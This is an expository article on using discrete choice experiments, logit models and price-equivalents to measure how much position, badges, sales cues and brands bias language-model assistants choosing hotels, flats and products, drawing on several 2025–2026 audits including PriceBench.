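# Measuring the Severity of AI Misbehaviour with Discrete Choice and Willingness-to-Pay Methods

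## How choice experiments put a price on a model's behaviour

Discrete choice methods are statistical techniques for inferring how much each feature of an option matters to a chooser, based on which options the chooser picks. Economists developed them to forecast how people would travel, and marketing researchers use similar methods to design products. When one of the features is a price, the methods also give a willingness to pay (WTP), the most money the chooser would give up for another feature. Researchers now run choice experiments on large language models, the systems behind AI assistants, because people ask these assistants to recommend hotels, products and job candidates. By varying what the assistant sees, an experimenter can work out how large a price difference would cancel a bias in its choices. The field lacks a common measure of how bad different biases are, and this price difference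 could serve as one.

Three audits from 2026 report their results in different units, so the results can't be compared to tell which model behaved worst. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) had twelve models choose among five hotels, and the models picked the last hotel on the list 3.7 percentage points less often than the first. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to estimate salaries from résumés with identical work histories, and the estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average for the male versions. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 matching prompts about Americans.

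Figures in the same unit can also mislead. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) tested six sales cues. At equal prices, the option with the cue won at least 95% of choices for every cue, but the price premium that cancelled the cue's effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

### Two rental flats

Suppose a user asks an assistant to choose between two rental flats. Each listing gives the monthly rent and the floor area, and some carry a "Featured" badge that any landlord can buy from the website. The user wants low rent and a lot of space, and doesn't care about badges. If the assistant picks a flat with a badge, that one choice is very little evidence that the badge influenced it, since the flat may also be the cheaper or the larger of the two. On a real website these features would probably be correlated, with badges on the more expensive flats.

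The experimenter therefore invents the listings, sets rent, area and badge independently at random, and records the assistant's choice in a few thousand pairs. This is a conjoint experiment, which varies several features independently so that their effects can be separated. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, contrast it with experiments that change several features together, such as the face, name and country of an immigrant in a news story. Such an experiment can show that the combination matters, but not which feature does.

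The design assumes that earlier pairs do not affect later answers and that the order of the options makes no difference. The first assumption holds almost automatically for a model that sees each pair in a fresh conversation, but may not hold for a person answering their tenth question. The second fails for some models, as the hotel audit shows. Auditors therefore have to randomise the order too, and can then measure its effect like that of any other feature.

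To get from choices to a price, the analyst needs a theory of how features turn into choices. The usual one is random utility. It gives every option a score, its utility, made of a part that depends on the measured features and an error term for everything else:

U = V + error

With invented coefficients, and with rent in dollars a month, area in square metres and the badge as 1 or 0, the measured part for the flats might be

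V = −0.005 × rent + 0.06 × area + 0.20 × badge

The assistant picks the flat with the higher total score. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability that it picks flat A over flat B takes a simple form known as the logit:

P(A) = exp(V(A)) / [exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B))]

If two flats are each 50 square metres and cost $1,200, their scores are equal and each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Adding a badge to flat A raises its score by 0.20 and its chance to 55%. In a real study, the analyst does not know the coefficients and looks for the values that make the observed choices most probable.

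Interpretations of the error term have changed with the chooser. The psychologists who first wrote down such models treated human choice as inherently random. The economist Daniel McFadden, according to the scientific background to his 2000 Nobel Prize, treated each person's choices as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst cannot see, such as differences in taste. For a language model, the error term can be read more literally. The model assigns a raw score to every possible next token (a word or word fragment) and then draws one at random, with a temperature setting that controls how random the draw is. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that when the model answers with a single token, "A" or "B", this procedure is exactly a random utility model of the logit type, in which the raw scores are the measured part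 and the error is the noise of the draw.

The proof establishes the form of the formula, but not that a model's raw scores are a weighted sum of rent, area and badge. The logit also implies that adding a third flat leaves the odds between the other two unchanged. But in Buchanan and Foster's experiments with investment portfolios, adding a plainly inferior third option could shift how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Many experimenters also set the temperature to zero, which removes the random noise from sampling. The error term then represents whatever the weighted sum leaves out.

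### From coefficients to dollars

In this model, the willingness to pay for a feature is its coefficient divided by the negative of the price coefficient. For the badge, that is 0.20 / 0.005, or $40 a month. If the rent of the flat with the badge rises to $1,240, the two scores are equal again and the assistant is again equally likely to choose either flat. An extra square metre is worth 0.06 / 0.005, or $12 a month.

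A chooser that follows the measured features more consistently has larger coefficients throughout, but the ratio stays the same because their common multiplier, called the scale, cancels. If all three coefficients doubled, the badge would raise the flat's chance of being chosen from 50% to 60% instead of 55%, but the badge's price would still be $40.

The $40 for a badge is better called a price-equivalent than a willingness to pay, because the assistant has no money and the user does not care about the badge. A price-equivalent is the price difference that exactly offsets a feature's effect on the model's choices, and the term does not imply that anybody values the feature. Some authors still use the older term. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) combined seven attributes of a Hong Kong hotel room, including price, into 480 possible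 rooms and paired these into 240 dilemmas. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro then chose a room in each dilemma on a user's behalf. The paper fitted a logit model to each model's answers and divided each attribute's coefficient by the price coefficient, as above.

Because the price coefficient is the denominator, the ratio becomes very large when that coefficient is close to zero. If the coefficient is positive, meaning the chooser appears to prefer paying more, the ratio has no sensible meaning. Reusens and colleagues left four smaller models out of their results because the fitted formula explained little, the models kept picking the first option whatever it was, or the price coefficient had the wrong sign. Carson and Czajkowski (2019) argue that the standard error of the ratio is undefined whenever the data don't rule out a true price coefficient near zero, though other choice modellers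 dispute this.

The average marginal component effect (AMCE), introduced by Hainmueller and colleagues, summarises the same experiment without the formula. It is the average change in the probability that an option is chosen when one of its features changes. For the badge, one compares how often the assistant picks a flat with the badge and without it, keeping the flat's rent and area and the rival flat the same. One then averages the difference over every combination of the other features, weighting each combination by how often it occurs. Because the experiment assigns features at random, simple comparisons of the observed choices are enough to estimate this average. The estimate holds whether the chooser maximises a utility, follows a rule of thumb or does something else.

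The AMCE doesn't need those assumptions, but it depends on the mix of options in the experiment. For example, with the coefficients above, equally large flats and no badge on the rival flat, the AMCE of the badge is 5.0 percentage points if the two rents are always the same. If one of the flats, picked at random, is always $600 cheaper, rent decides nearly every choice and the AMCE falls to 0.9 points. The badge has a price of $40 in both experiments. A reader who saw only the two AMCEs might think that one assistant was five times as biased as another, although both figures describe the same assistant.

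Some published audits also report prices that depend on the price range used to calculate them. Baig and colleagues convert AMCEs into money by dividing them by the AMCE of price. Raising a hotel's price from $129 to $249 a night lowers its chance of being chosen by 30.0 points, or about a quarter of a point per dollar. Being listed first raises that chance by 2.9 points over the average of the other four positions, so they value first place at $11.70 a night. But the first $60 of the price rise lowers the chance by 21.4 points and the second $60 by only 8.7. First place would be worth about $8 using the rate for the first $60, and about $20 using the rate for the second. The published interval of $8.60 to $14.90 covers sampling error but not this choice of range. It also doesn't show how much the models differ. Most of the twelve hardly responded to position, while Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured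 the first hotel by about 26 points.

### Three ways to go wrong

A price describes a model's choices, but we need a benchmark to call those choices a deviation. The benchmark could be the user's wishes, the choices people make, or a rule that some feature must not affect the choice. The same price can mean quite different things depending on the benchmark.

The badge should not affect the choice, so its correct price is zero and the whole $40 is deviation. A higher figure would mean a stronger bias. The same is true of a hotel's place on the list and of a name or pronoun on a résumé, though a name or pronoun should be ignored because of law and fairness, not just because the user is indifferent to it.

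Floor area is different, because the user does want space. Suppose the user would pay $20 a month for another square metre, while the assistant's choices imply $12. The deviation is $8, and finding it requires measuring the user's preferences as well as the assistant's. In the hotel audit, the models' choices implied that an eco-label was worth $46.40 a night, which made it the third most important feature. In studies of human travellers it is typically a minor one, so the models seem to give it too much weight. How far they overweight it is unclear, because the comparison is between rankings, not dollar amounts, and because one of the three imaginary travellers in the prompts had said that sustainability mattered.

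Human choice rates can also be a misleading benchmark here. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that shopping agents built on GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models responded more strongly than people did to ratings, prices and persuasive nudges, sometimes by a factor of three to ten or more. Willingness to pay is the ratio of a feature's effect to the effect of price. If both are inflated by the same factor, the ratio doesn't change, and an agent can have the same willingness to pay as a human while choosing far more rigidly.

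There are also things an assistant should not trade away. Suppose a user in a wheelchair has asked for a flat with step-free access, and the fitted coefficient for that feature is 0.75, which makes it worth $150 a month. The assistant would then choose a flat with stairs 56% of the time if that flat were $200 cheaper. No rent reduction makes that flat acceptable, so any finite price is a failure. An assistant whose choices put step-free access at $1,500 is still closer to what the user asked for than one at $150, whereas for a badge the larger number is worse. Ranking biases by price without first sorting them by benchmark will therefore put some of them in the wrong order.

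Refusals are hard to fit into a choice experiment because a model that declines to answer has not chosen. Kashif and colleagues ran seven automatic bias detectors over the responses in their study. None identified the gap in refusals, because each detector scores one response at a time and the gap is visible only when many responses are compared. A conjoint analysis that discards refusals as missing data would also miss the gap.

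### Two lines of descent

These methods join two older traditions, one of which is choice modelling. Psychologists had worked on probabilistic choice since the 1920s, and logit formulas were already in use by the early 1970s. McFadden's 1972 working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, published in 1974, derived the formula from an economic theory of how a population chooses. He tested the approach on BART, the San Francisco area rail system then under construction. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. He later wrote in Access Magazine that they had been right partly for the wrong reasons, because they had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. Conjoint analysis developed in parallel, in marketing,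 from the early 1970s.

The other tradition is the discrimination audit with matched applications. Researchers in Britain were sending employers fictitious applications by 1970. In the best-known study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 résumés, randomly assigning White-sounding or African American-sounding names. Résumés with White-sounding names got about one callback for every 10 sent, and those with African American-sounding names about one for every 15. A White-sounding name brought as many additional callbacks as eight more years of experience.

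That is an exchange rate, the quantity of one good that a chooser treats as equal to a given quantity of another. It expresses the effect of race in the same way that the $40 expresses the effect of the badge. It is more vivid than a ratio of callback rates, but it still leaves out how many people employers passed over, what the jobs would have been worth to those people, and how often the same applicant was passed over. Severity, meaning how bad a deviation is, depends on who is harmed, how much and how often, and none of these enters the division that produces a price. If an assistant marked down flats by $40 a month for lacking a badge, and marked down tenants by $40 a month for having a foreign surname, the two prices would be equal, though few people would consider them equally bad. The question is therefore whether a price measures severity at all and, if it does so only in part, what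 else one has to know.

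## The price difference that cancels a bias

The badge's $40 came from a formula that the analyst fits to thousands of choices. There is a more direct way to find such a price. Put the badge on one of two equal flats, raise that flat's rent, and see how far it can go before the assistant picks it only half the time. Buecheler and colleagues audited shopping assistants in this way. Write g for the premium on the favoured product, as a percentage of its rival's price, and S(g) for the share of trials in which the model picks it. The price-equivalent (PE) is then

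PE = the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ 1/2

For the flats, this would be $40 on a rent of $1,200, or 3.3%. The definition doesn't assume a utility function or a particular curve, but the share must start above one half and fall to one half within the range of prices tested. The share is an average over the products in the test and the order in which the model sees them, so a price-equivalent depends on the model, the prompt and the set of products as well as the sales cue.

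### Running the test

Buecheler and colleagues wrote twelve pairs of product listings, six for headphones and six for coffee machines. The two products in a pair have the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. One pair describes two over-ear headphones, each priced at $129.99 and rated 4.4 by 4,400 buyers. The researchers added one sentence to one of the descriptions, such as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." They told the model that a customer wanted headphones and asked whether it would recommend the left or the right option.

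They repeated this at eight premiums: 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26%. The steps are smaller at the low end because most cues lose their advantage there. At each premium, they showed the model each pair 24 times. The sentence was on the first product in half of these trials and on the second in the other half, and in each case that product appeared equally often on the left and on the right. This keeps a preference for one product's name, or for whichever option comes first, from being mistaken for an effect of the sentence. Testing one cue on one model took 1,152 trials (6 pairs × 8 premiums × 24 trials).

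The 50% crossing point comes from a straight line between the premiums on either side of it. If a model picked the favoured product 62% of the time at a 12% premium and 38% of the time at 18%, the price-equivalent would be 15%. For the best-seller sentence on headphones, GPT-4o's price-equivalent was 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 product.

An experiment cannot always find the price difference that cancels a bias. If a model still picks the favoured product more often than the alternative at the highest premium tested, the price-equivalent is larger than that premium, but by an unknown amount. A cue can also make a model less likely to pick a product. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked headphones marked "Only a few left in stock" in just 19% of trials, so their price-equivalent is zero or less. Measuring how much less would have required discounts, which the experiment did not include.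 Statisticians call both kinds of result censored, and a ranking should not treat either as an exact value.

In a control with two identical products and no cue, only the price differed. GPT-4o recommended the more expensive product in 2% of trials when it cost 2% more. Amazon's Nova Micro did so in 44% of trials even when it cost 10% more. When a model responds this weakly to price, it can take a very large price difference to cancel even a weak cue.

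The main audit consisted of 113,472 trials on seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Nova Micro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Only GPT-4o was tested on every cue.

### When every cue wins

Most audits report how much a cue changes the rate at which a model chooses an option. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, for example, covers 17 models and more than 80,000 shopping experiments, and reports effects in percentage points. But a choice rate cannot exceed 100%, and even a trivial difference between otherwise equal products can raise it to that limit. The table shows GPT-4o's results for some of the cues that Buecheler and colleagues tested.

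| Sentence in the listing | Share of choices at equal price (headphones) | Price-equivalent, headphones | Price-equivalent, coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Recommended by experts | 100% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
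| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (rival: 1 in 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3% | over 26% |
| A popular choice | 67% | 0.7% | 1.1% |

An expert's recommendation has a price-equivalent ten times that of a printed serial number, even though their choice rates are about the same. All six cues with choice rates of at least 95% at equal prices would look much the same in an ordinary audit, which measures only choice rates.

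More trials would hardly help. Under the logit formula, a utility advantage of 5 wins 99.3% of choices and an advantage of 10 wins 99.995%. Over the 144 trials that each cue had at equal prices, the expected totals are about 143 and 144 wins. Yet if the response to price is the same for both cues, cancelling the second cue's effect would take twice the price difference.

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found the same ceiling effect with brands. They showed GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions, nine of them from invented brands. The models recommended the one real brand in all 670 valid trials. Yet in a further experiment, an invented brand needed to be only about 7.3% cheaper to win half the time.

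The extra resolution comes from varying something else against the cue, which need not be money. Chu and Hou also found that authority claims, such as a made-up clinical trial, had the same effect as 0.17 extra rating points, 1.9 times as many reviews or a 15.3% discount. They obtained the discount by measuring how often the claim beat the real brand in one experiment and finding the price cut that won equally often in another. This matching fails when the win rate is near 100%, and with Gemini 3 Flash the claim won 99% of the time. Putting the cue and the price in the same trial, as Buecheler and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

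### Scarcity and framing swap places

The two measures can also rank cues differently. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time and those with the favourable wording about returns 72% of the time. But the scarcity message lost its advantage at a price premium of 1.6%, while the favourable wording kept its advantage up to a premium of 22.3%.

This reversal could not happen in the example of the flats, where each cue adds a fixed amount to the score and each dollar subtracts a fixed amount. There, if a cue gets its product chosen more often at equal prices, it also takes a larger premium to cancel. The reversal means that the response to price changes with the cue. When Buecheler and colleagues fitted a separate logit to each condition, the log-odds of choosing the more expensive product fell with each percentage point of premium by about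 1.1 with no cue, about 0.3 with the best-seller sentence, and about 0.1 with the wording about returns. The usual model, with one coefficient per cue and a single coefficient for price, would not capture this change.

The two cues were tested against different alternatives, so their effects aren't quite comparable. The scarcity message competed against a listing with no added sentence, whereas "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" competed against a listing that said "1 out of 10 buyers returns it." The 22.3% therefore combines the benefit of the favourable wording with the harm of the unfavourable one. A seller who controls only one of the two listings might gain much less.

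The exact percentages also call for some caution. The best-seller sentence was worth from 10% to over 26% depending on the headphone pair, or from about $7 to more than $39, and there were only six pairs. When the researchers asked GPT-4o the same question in four different ways, the price-equivalents of the strongest cues moved by up to about 8 points. They recommend relying on the order of the cues and on rough size bands. The results are sensible at that level of detail. For example, a recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6% on a coffee machine, while one from audio experts was worth only 1.9%.

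### The value of being listed first

Baig and colleagues calculated their hotel prices from average effects instead of searching for a crossing point. Each of their five hotel cards had a randomly assigned price ($129, $189 or $249), guest rating, number of reviews, date of last review, chain status, eco-label and indication of whether management answers reviews. The order was random too. Each of the twelve models (including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 3B) made 3,024 choices in the main experiment.

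The researchers decided before collecting the data to convert effects into dollars only if the models chose hotels less often at each higher price ($129, $189 and $249), to rule out a price effect with the wrong sign. The pooled results passed this test, as did those for each of the three imaginary travellers.

Their figure of $11.70 a night for first place is the 2.9-point advantage of that position divided by the 0.25 points a hotel lost per extra dollar. The figure depends on the price range used. Hotels lost 21.4 points when the price rose from $129 to $189, which gives about $8. They lost only 8.7 more when it rose from $189 to $249, which gives about $20.

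Most of the apparent fall in the models' sensitivity to an extra dollar at higher prices comes from measuring it in percentage points. With five hotels and three equally common prices, the published effects imply that the models picked a $129 hotel about 37% of the time it appeared, a $189 hotel 16% and a $249 hotel 7%. The first price step lowers the share by 21 points and the second by only 9, but a share of 16% cannot fall by another 21 points. Proportionally, the steps are nearly the same, since the first divides the share by 2.4 and the second by 2.2. The models picked the first-listed hotel about 15% more often than a hotel further down, and a price rise of roughly $10 would cancel that advantage in either half of the range. This is a rough calculation from averages over all twelve models, but it suggests that a logit would have given a steadier figure than dividing one average effect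 by another.

The same division can also produce price differences larger than any the experiment tested. A rise in rating from 3.9 to 4.7 stars is worth $126.40 by this method, although the cheapest and most expensive hotels were only $120 apart.

Pooling the models also hides how much they differ. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. If the twelve models counted equally, it alone would contribute about 2.2 points, or about three quarters, of the 2.9-point average advantage. The pooled estimate of $11.70 therefore greatly understates the bias of Gemini 2.0 Flash and overstates that of most of the others.

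### From dollars to price ratios

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) estimated the price difference equivalent to a change in a product's position on the page, using a simulated online shop called ACES. The model sees eight products in two rows of four and puts one in the basket. The experiment covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, with 500 randomised pages in each. The researchers shuffled the products, moved badges around and changed each product's price, rating and number of reviews at random.

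Their logit uses the logarithm of the price. A price increase then has the same effect whenever it is the same percentage, so a 10% increase counts equally for toothpaste and for a washing machine. To find the price-equivalent of the top row, one looks for the factor λ by which the price must rise to cancel the row's coefficient:

β(row) + β(price) × ln λ = 0, so λ = exp(−β(row) / β(price))

For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient on the top row was 1.224 and the coefficient on log price was −1.623. This gives λ = exp(0.754) = 2.13, so a product in the top row could cost 113% more than in the bottom row and still be as likely to be chosen. GPT-4.1's coefficients of 1.045 and −1.612 give 91%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.344 and −2.190 give 17%. An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop offset price increases of 92%, 65% and 138% for the three models, in the same order. A "Sponsored" label made a product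 less likely to be chosen, and sellers would have to cut their prices by 8 to 14% to compensate.

Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment less than two months later and then tried two new prompts. One told the model not to be influenced by position. The other added that the user was price sensitive. Applying the formula to the published coefficients gives these values for the top row:

| Model | August 2025 | September 2025 | Told to ignore position | Also told that the user is price sensitive |
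|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +113% | +105% | +80% | +11% |
| GPT-4.1 | +91% | +97% | +75% | +7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +17% | +40% | +23% | −3% |

Gemini's figure more than doubled while the prompt stayed the same. An instruction to ignore position left most of the bias in place, but a short remark about the user's budget removed nearly all of it. Part of that reduction is arithmetic, because the formula divides by the price coefficient, which the remark more than tripled. A price for Claude Sonnet 4's position bias would therefore be misleading unless reported with the prompt that produced it.

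The largest figures also lie well beyond most of the data. The researchers multiplied each product's original price by a random factor, and fewer than 1% of these factors raised a price by as much as 113%. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 depends on the logarithmic curve holding where there are hardly any observations.

Buecheler and colleagues also priced position, by measuring how much more the first of two identical products could cost before the model stopped favouring it. The difference was 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.0% for GPT-4o, around a hundredth of the ACES figures for models from the same two companies. The model versions differ, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. When two products differ only in price, a 2% saving is reason enough to choose the cheaper one. On a page of eight different products, ratings, reviews and brands also matter, so price carries less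 weight. Claude Sonnet 4's bias was just as large when it received the products as a plain text list, with first place worth 118% more than last, so screenshots don't explain the gap. Price-equivalents from different experiments are therefore not necessarily comparable, even though they share a unit.

### Which price curve?

Whether a straight line or a logarithm fits better depends on the model. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among 179 real New York hotels and fitted both to each model's answers. Of the 21 models that clearly preferred lower prices, the straight line fitted ten better, the logarithm fitted ten better, and one was a tie. The straight line fitted better for the models that responded most strongly to price, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For them, a $20 discount has the same effect on a $100 room as on an $800 room. For the models with a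 logarithmic response, the effect is almost nine times as large on the $100 room.

When price enters as a logarithm, the dollar value of a feature depends on the starting price. Kireyev uses $250 and finds that one extra point on a ten-point review scale is worth $107 to GPT-5.4. At $125, the same coefficients would give half as much. The $107 also depends on using a logarithm, although a straight line fits GPT-5.4 and some other models better.

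The dollar value of a rating point depends on the formula as well as the starting price. Kireyev's formula takes the exchange rate for a very small change in rating and scales it up to a full point, which gives $107 for GPT-5.4 at a starting price of $250. The ACES formula finds the price that cancels the whole change. A room rated one point higher could cost $384 and tie with a $250 room, a premium of $134. A room rated one point lower would have to cost $163, a discount of $87. All three figures follow from the same two coefficients.

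These figures are nearly equal for small effects but differ widely for large ones. Kireyev reports $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini, the highest value in the study. Fully cancelling one extra point would take a premium of almost $18,000, although no hotel in the study cost more than $1,650 a night. A premium that large mostly reflects how little weight the model gave to price.

Some models follow neither curve. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B hardly distinguished between prices up to about $200 and became less likely to choose a room above that, so a price rise that stays below $200 does not cancel a bias. GPT-5.4 Nano was more likely to choose rooms priced slightly above the cheapest tenth than the very cheapest rooms, possibly because it treated a low price as a sign of poor quality. For such a model, a small premium can add to a bias instead of offsetting it.

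Searching for a crossing point avoids most of these difficulties because it assumes a straight line only between two neighbouring premiums. It still involves other assumptions. Buecheler and colleagues average results across headphones costing from $60 to $200 at the same percentage premiums, which treats the percentage, rather than the dollar amount, as the natural unit. The method also needs a separate series of trials for each cue, while one conjoint experiment can estimate prices for every feature at once.

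### What the number means

People can understand a price-equivalent without knowing anything about logits. In GPT-4o's choices, a sentence about 10,000 customers has the same effect as a $17 discount on $130 headphones, although the buyer saves nothing. The unit also puts very different influences on one scale, so a hotelier or a regulator can quickly see which ones matter. In the hotel audit, being listed first was worth $11.70 a night and a rise in rating from 3.9 to 4.3 stars was worth $40.30, while a visible reply from the management was worth about 50 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

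The $17 is the most the seller could add to the price before losing the advantage, not the buyer's loss. That loss depends on the prices sellers set.

The effect of such a sentence isn't necessarily all bias. A true statement that experts recommend a product is evidence about its quality, and a sensible adviser might give it some weight. Buecheler and colleagues therefore separate cues that carry information from changes that affect only the wording. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" state the same fact, so any price difference between them is due to presentation. For the best-seller sentence, the price-equivalent combines the value of the information with the effect of the sales talk, and the experiment can't separate them.

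The same paper states that a price-equivalent is "not welfare or WTP." Willingness to pay would require a particular user with a budget, and a reason for the chooser to reveal what that user wants. The paper's prompt mentions only "a customer", and the model loses nothing by recommending an expensive product. The model would also have to treat price only as a cost, not as a sign of quality. A share of one half may not mean that the model is indifferent, because a model that always picks the first option will also choose the favoured product half the time when the order is balanced.

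*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) makes a similar distinction by treating an assistant's choices as an imperfect reflection of its user's preferences. Kireyev does use the term willingness to pay, and compares the models with people. Published estimates of what one review point is worth to human guests range from nothing to about $61 a night, compared with $68 to $1,071 for the models. Because willingness to pay is a ratio, the models' higher figures could result from giving quality a lot of weight or from giving price very little. Kireyev also points out that the human studies measured different things and that nobody has yet given people the same hotel choices.

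### A price list for sellers

An auditor can use a table of price-equivalents to see which cues to worry about, but a seller can also use it to choose which cues to include. Buecheler and colleagues demonstrated this. For each of five headphone pairs, they measured nine possible sentences on GPT-4o, selected the one with the highest price-equivalent and tested it again in new trials. The selected sentence was worth 13.3 percentage points more than the average of the nine. Selecting by choice rate would have worked less well, because several strong cues would have tied at 100%.

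Sellers can also use the shape of the price response. Kireyev notes that a hotel can get a model with a price threshold to choose it by pricing just below that threshold, and can gain from not being the cheapest option when a model tends to avoid very low prices. Baig and colleagues offer their dollar values to hotel managers as a guide to where to invest, and their results would favour investing in an eco-label over replying to reviews. They disclose that two of the three authors work for a company in the hospitality sector.

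Sellers can also gain market share without changing their prices. Allouah and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a product's features and its rivals' sales figures, and had it rewrite the product's title without inventing anything. A single rewrite raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Only a quarter of the individual changes were statistically significant, but some were large, such as one mousepad's gain of 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer.

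Buecheler and colleagues use truthfulness to decide whether a sales text is acceptable. They treat every cue in their study as true of the product, and they released their data and code but not a collection of optimised sales texts. But their experiment includes no check on whether a claim is true. The models that Chu and Hou tested didn't check claims either, and often accepted invented clinical evidence.

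The value of a cue depends on how many sellers use it. In Chu and Hou's experiments, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8% when one invented brand made an authority claim. When all nine made one, the real brand's share recovered to 93.8%, and the average benefit of making the claim almost vanished. Brands that did not make the claim while others did got no recommendations. A price-equivalent measured against a rival without the cue therefore describes the advantage of the first seller to use it, and overstates the cue's value once it is common.

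## Telling a strong bias from a weak response to price

A high price-equivalent can mean that a feature influences a model strongly, or that the model pays little attention to price. The number is a fraction. For a simple logit, Buecheler and colleagues write it as

price-equivalent = δ / λ

Here δ is how much the feature raises an option's score, and λ, the price sensitivity, is how much each extra dollar or percentage point lowers that score. The price-equivalent doubles if δ doubles, but also if λ halves.

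Consider three invented assistants choosing between flats. They all give a square metre the same weight, 0.06.

| Assistant | Badge coefficient | Rent coefficient | Picks the badge at equal rents | Picks the cheaper of two identical flats, $200 apart | Price of the badge | Badge in floor area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | −0.005 | 55% | 73% | $40 | 3.3 m² |
| B | 0.20 | −0.0005 | 55% | 52% | $400 | 3.3 m² |
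| C | 2.00 | −0.005 | 88% | 73% | $400 | 33 m² |

A and B favour the badge equally, but cancelling its effect takes ten times as much money for B as for A, because B's choices barely respond to rent. B and C both have a price of $400, but B's comes from this weak response to rent and C's from a strong bias towards the badge. A landlord deciding how much extra rent a badge will support needs only the $400. A developer who wants to repair the assistant needs to know what produces that figure, because hiding the badges would fix C but B would still barely respond to rent.

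Real models differ in the same way. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose headphones "recommended by audio experts" 75% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose them 78%. The price-equivalent was 1.6% for Sonnet and 4.0% for Haiku, which responds less sharply to price. Nova Micro hardly responds to price even when nothing else differs. It still chose headphones with the best-seller sentence about 70% of the time when they cost more than twice as much as the alternative.

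### Why a coefficient has no unit of its own

It might seem simpler to skip the division and compare the pull itself across models. The trouble is that choices reveal the pull only relative to the noise in them. Write the error term as σe, where e is noise of a standard size and σ is the amount of it. The assistant picks flat A over flat B when

V(A) + σe(A) > V(B) + σe(B)

Dividing both sides by σ does not change which flat wins:

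V(A)/σ + e(A) > V(B)/σ + e(B)

An assistant with coefficients twice as large and twice as much noise would therefore make the same choices, so no amount of data would be enough to distinguish the two. Statistical software deals with this by fixing σ at 1. If the true coefficient is β, the software reports β/σ, where 1/σ is called the scale.

A language model's temperature works like σ. The model divides its raw scores by the temperature before drawing a token, so halving the temperature doubles every coefficient without changing how the model weighs rent against badges. If the badge coefficient is 0.40 in one model and 0.20 in another, the first model may have a stronger bias or just less noise. A price avoids this ambiguity, because 1/σ multiplies both coefficients and cancels in the ratio. But the price alone can't show whether an unusual value comes from the weight on the badge or the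 weight on rent.

Measuring the bias in a second unit can help tell the two apart. In the table, the badge is worth 3.3 square metres to both A and B, which suggests that B's weight on rent is the unusual one. To C it is worth 33 square metres. The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. Coefficients on an earlier web page about PriceBench, the hotel benchmark by Kireyev, imply that free cancellation on a $250 room is worth about $180 to Phi-4 14B and $273 to GPT-5.4 Nano. On the ten-point review scale, it is worth 0.89 points to Phi-4 14B and 0.55 to GPT-5.4 Nano. GPT-5.4 Nano's value is higher in dollars because it responds less to price, and lower in review points because it responds strongly to reviews.

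Marketing researchers faced this problem when they compared groups of consumers. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for whether two groups differ in what they want or only in how consistently they choose. If only the noise in their choices differs, every coefficient in one group is the same multiple of its counterpart in the other, and plotting one set against the other gives a straight line through the origin. It makes sense to ask which group is noisier only if the data pass this test.

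Researchers still dispute how much of the variation between people is due to noise. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2010) describes the view that much of the apparent variation in taste is really variation in scale, and fits ten data sets with a model that allows for both. Davis, Burton and Kragt relay other choice modellers' warning that even such a model may not separate the two. Auditing language models is easier in one respect, because an experimenter can collect thousands of answers from each language model and fit each model's answers separately, without assuming how tastes vary across a population. The coefficients are still in units of each language model's own noise.

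### Twenty-eight models book a hotel

PriceBench is the largest attempt so far to measure the consistency of language models' choices separately from their preferences. Half of its 3,600 tasks offer two New York hotels, and half offer three. Each hotel's star rating, neighbourhood, chain and amenities stay the same, while its price, room type, cancellation terms, breakfast, review score and number of reviews vary each time it appears. Kireyev ran the tasks on 28 models at temperature zero, with the options in both orders, and told the models nothing about the guest.

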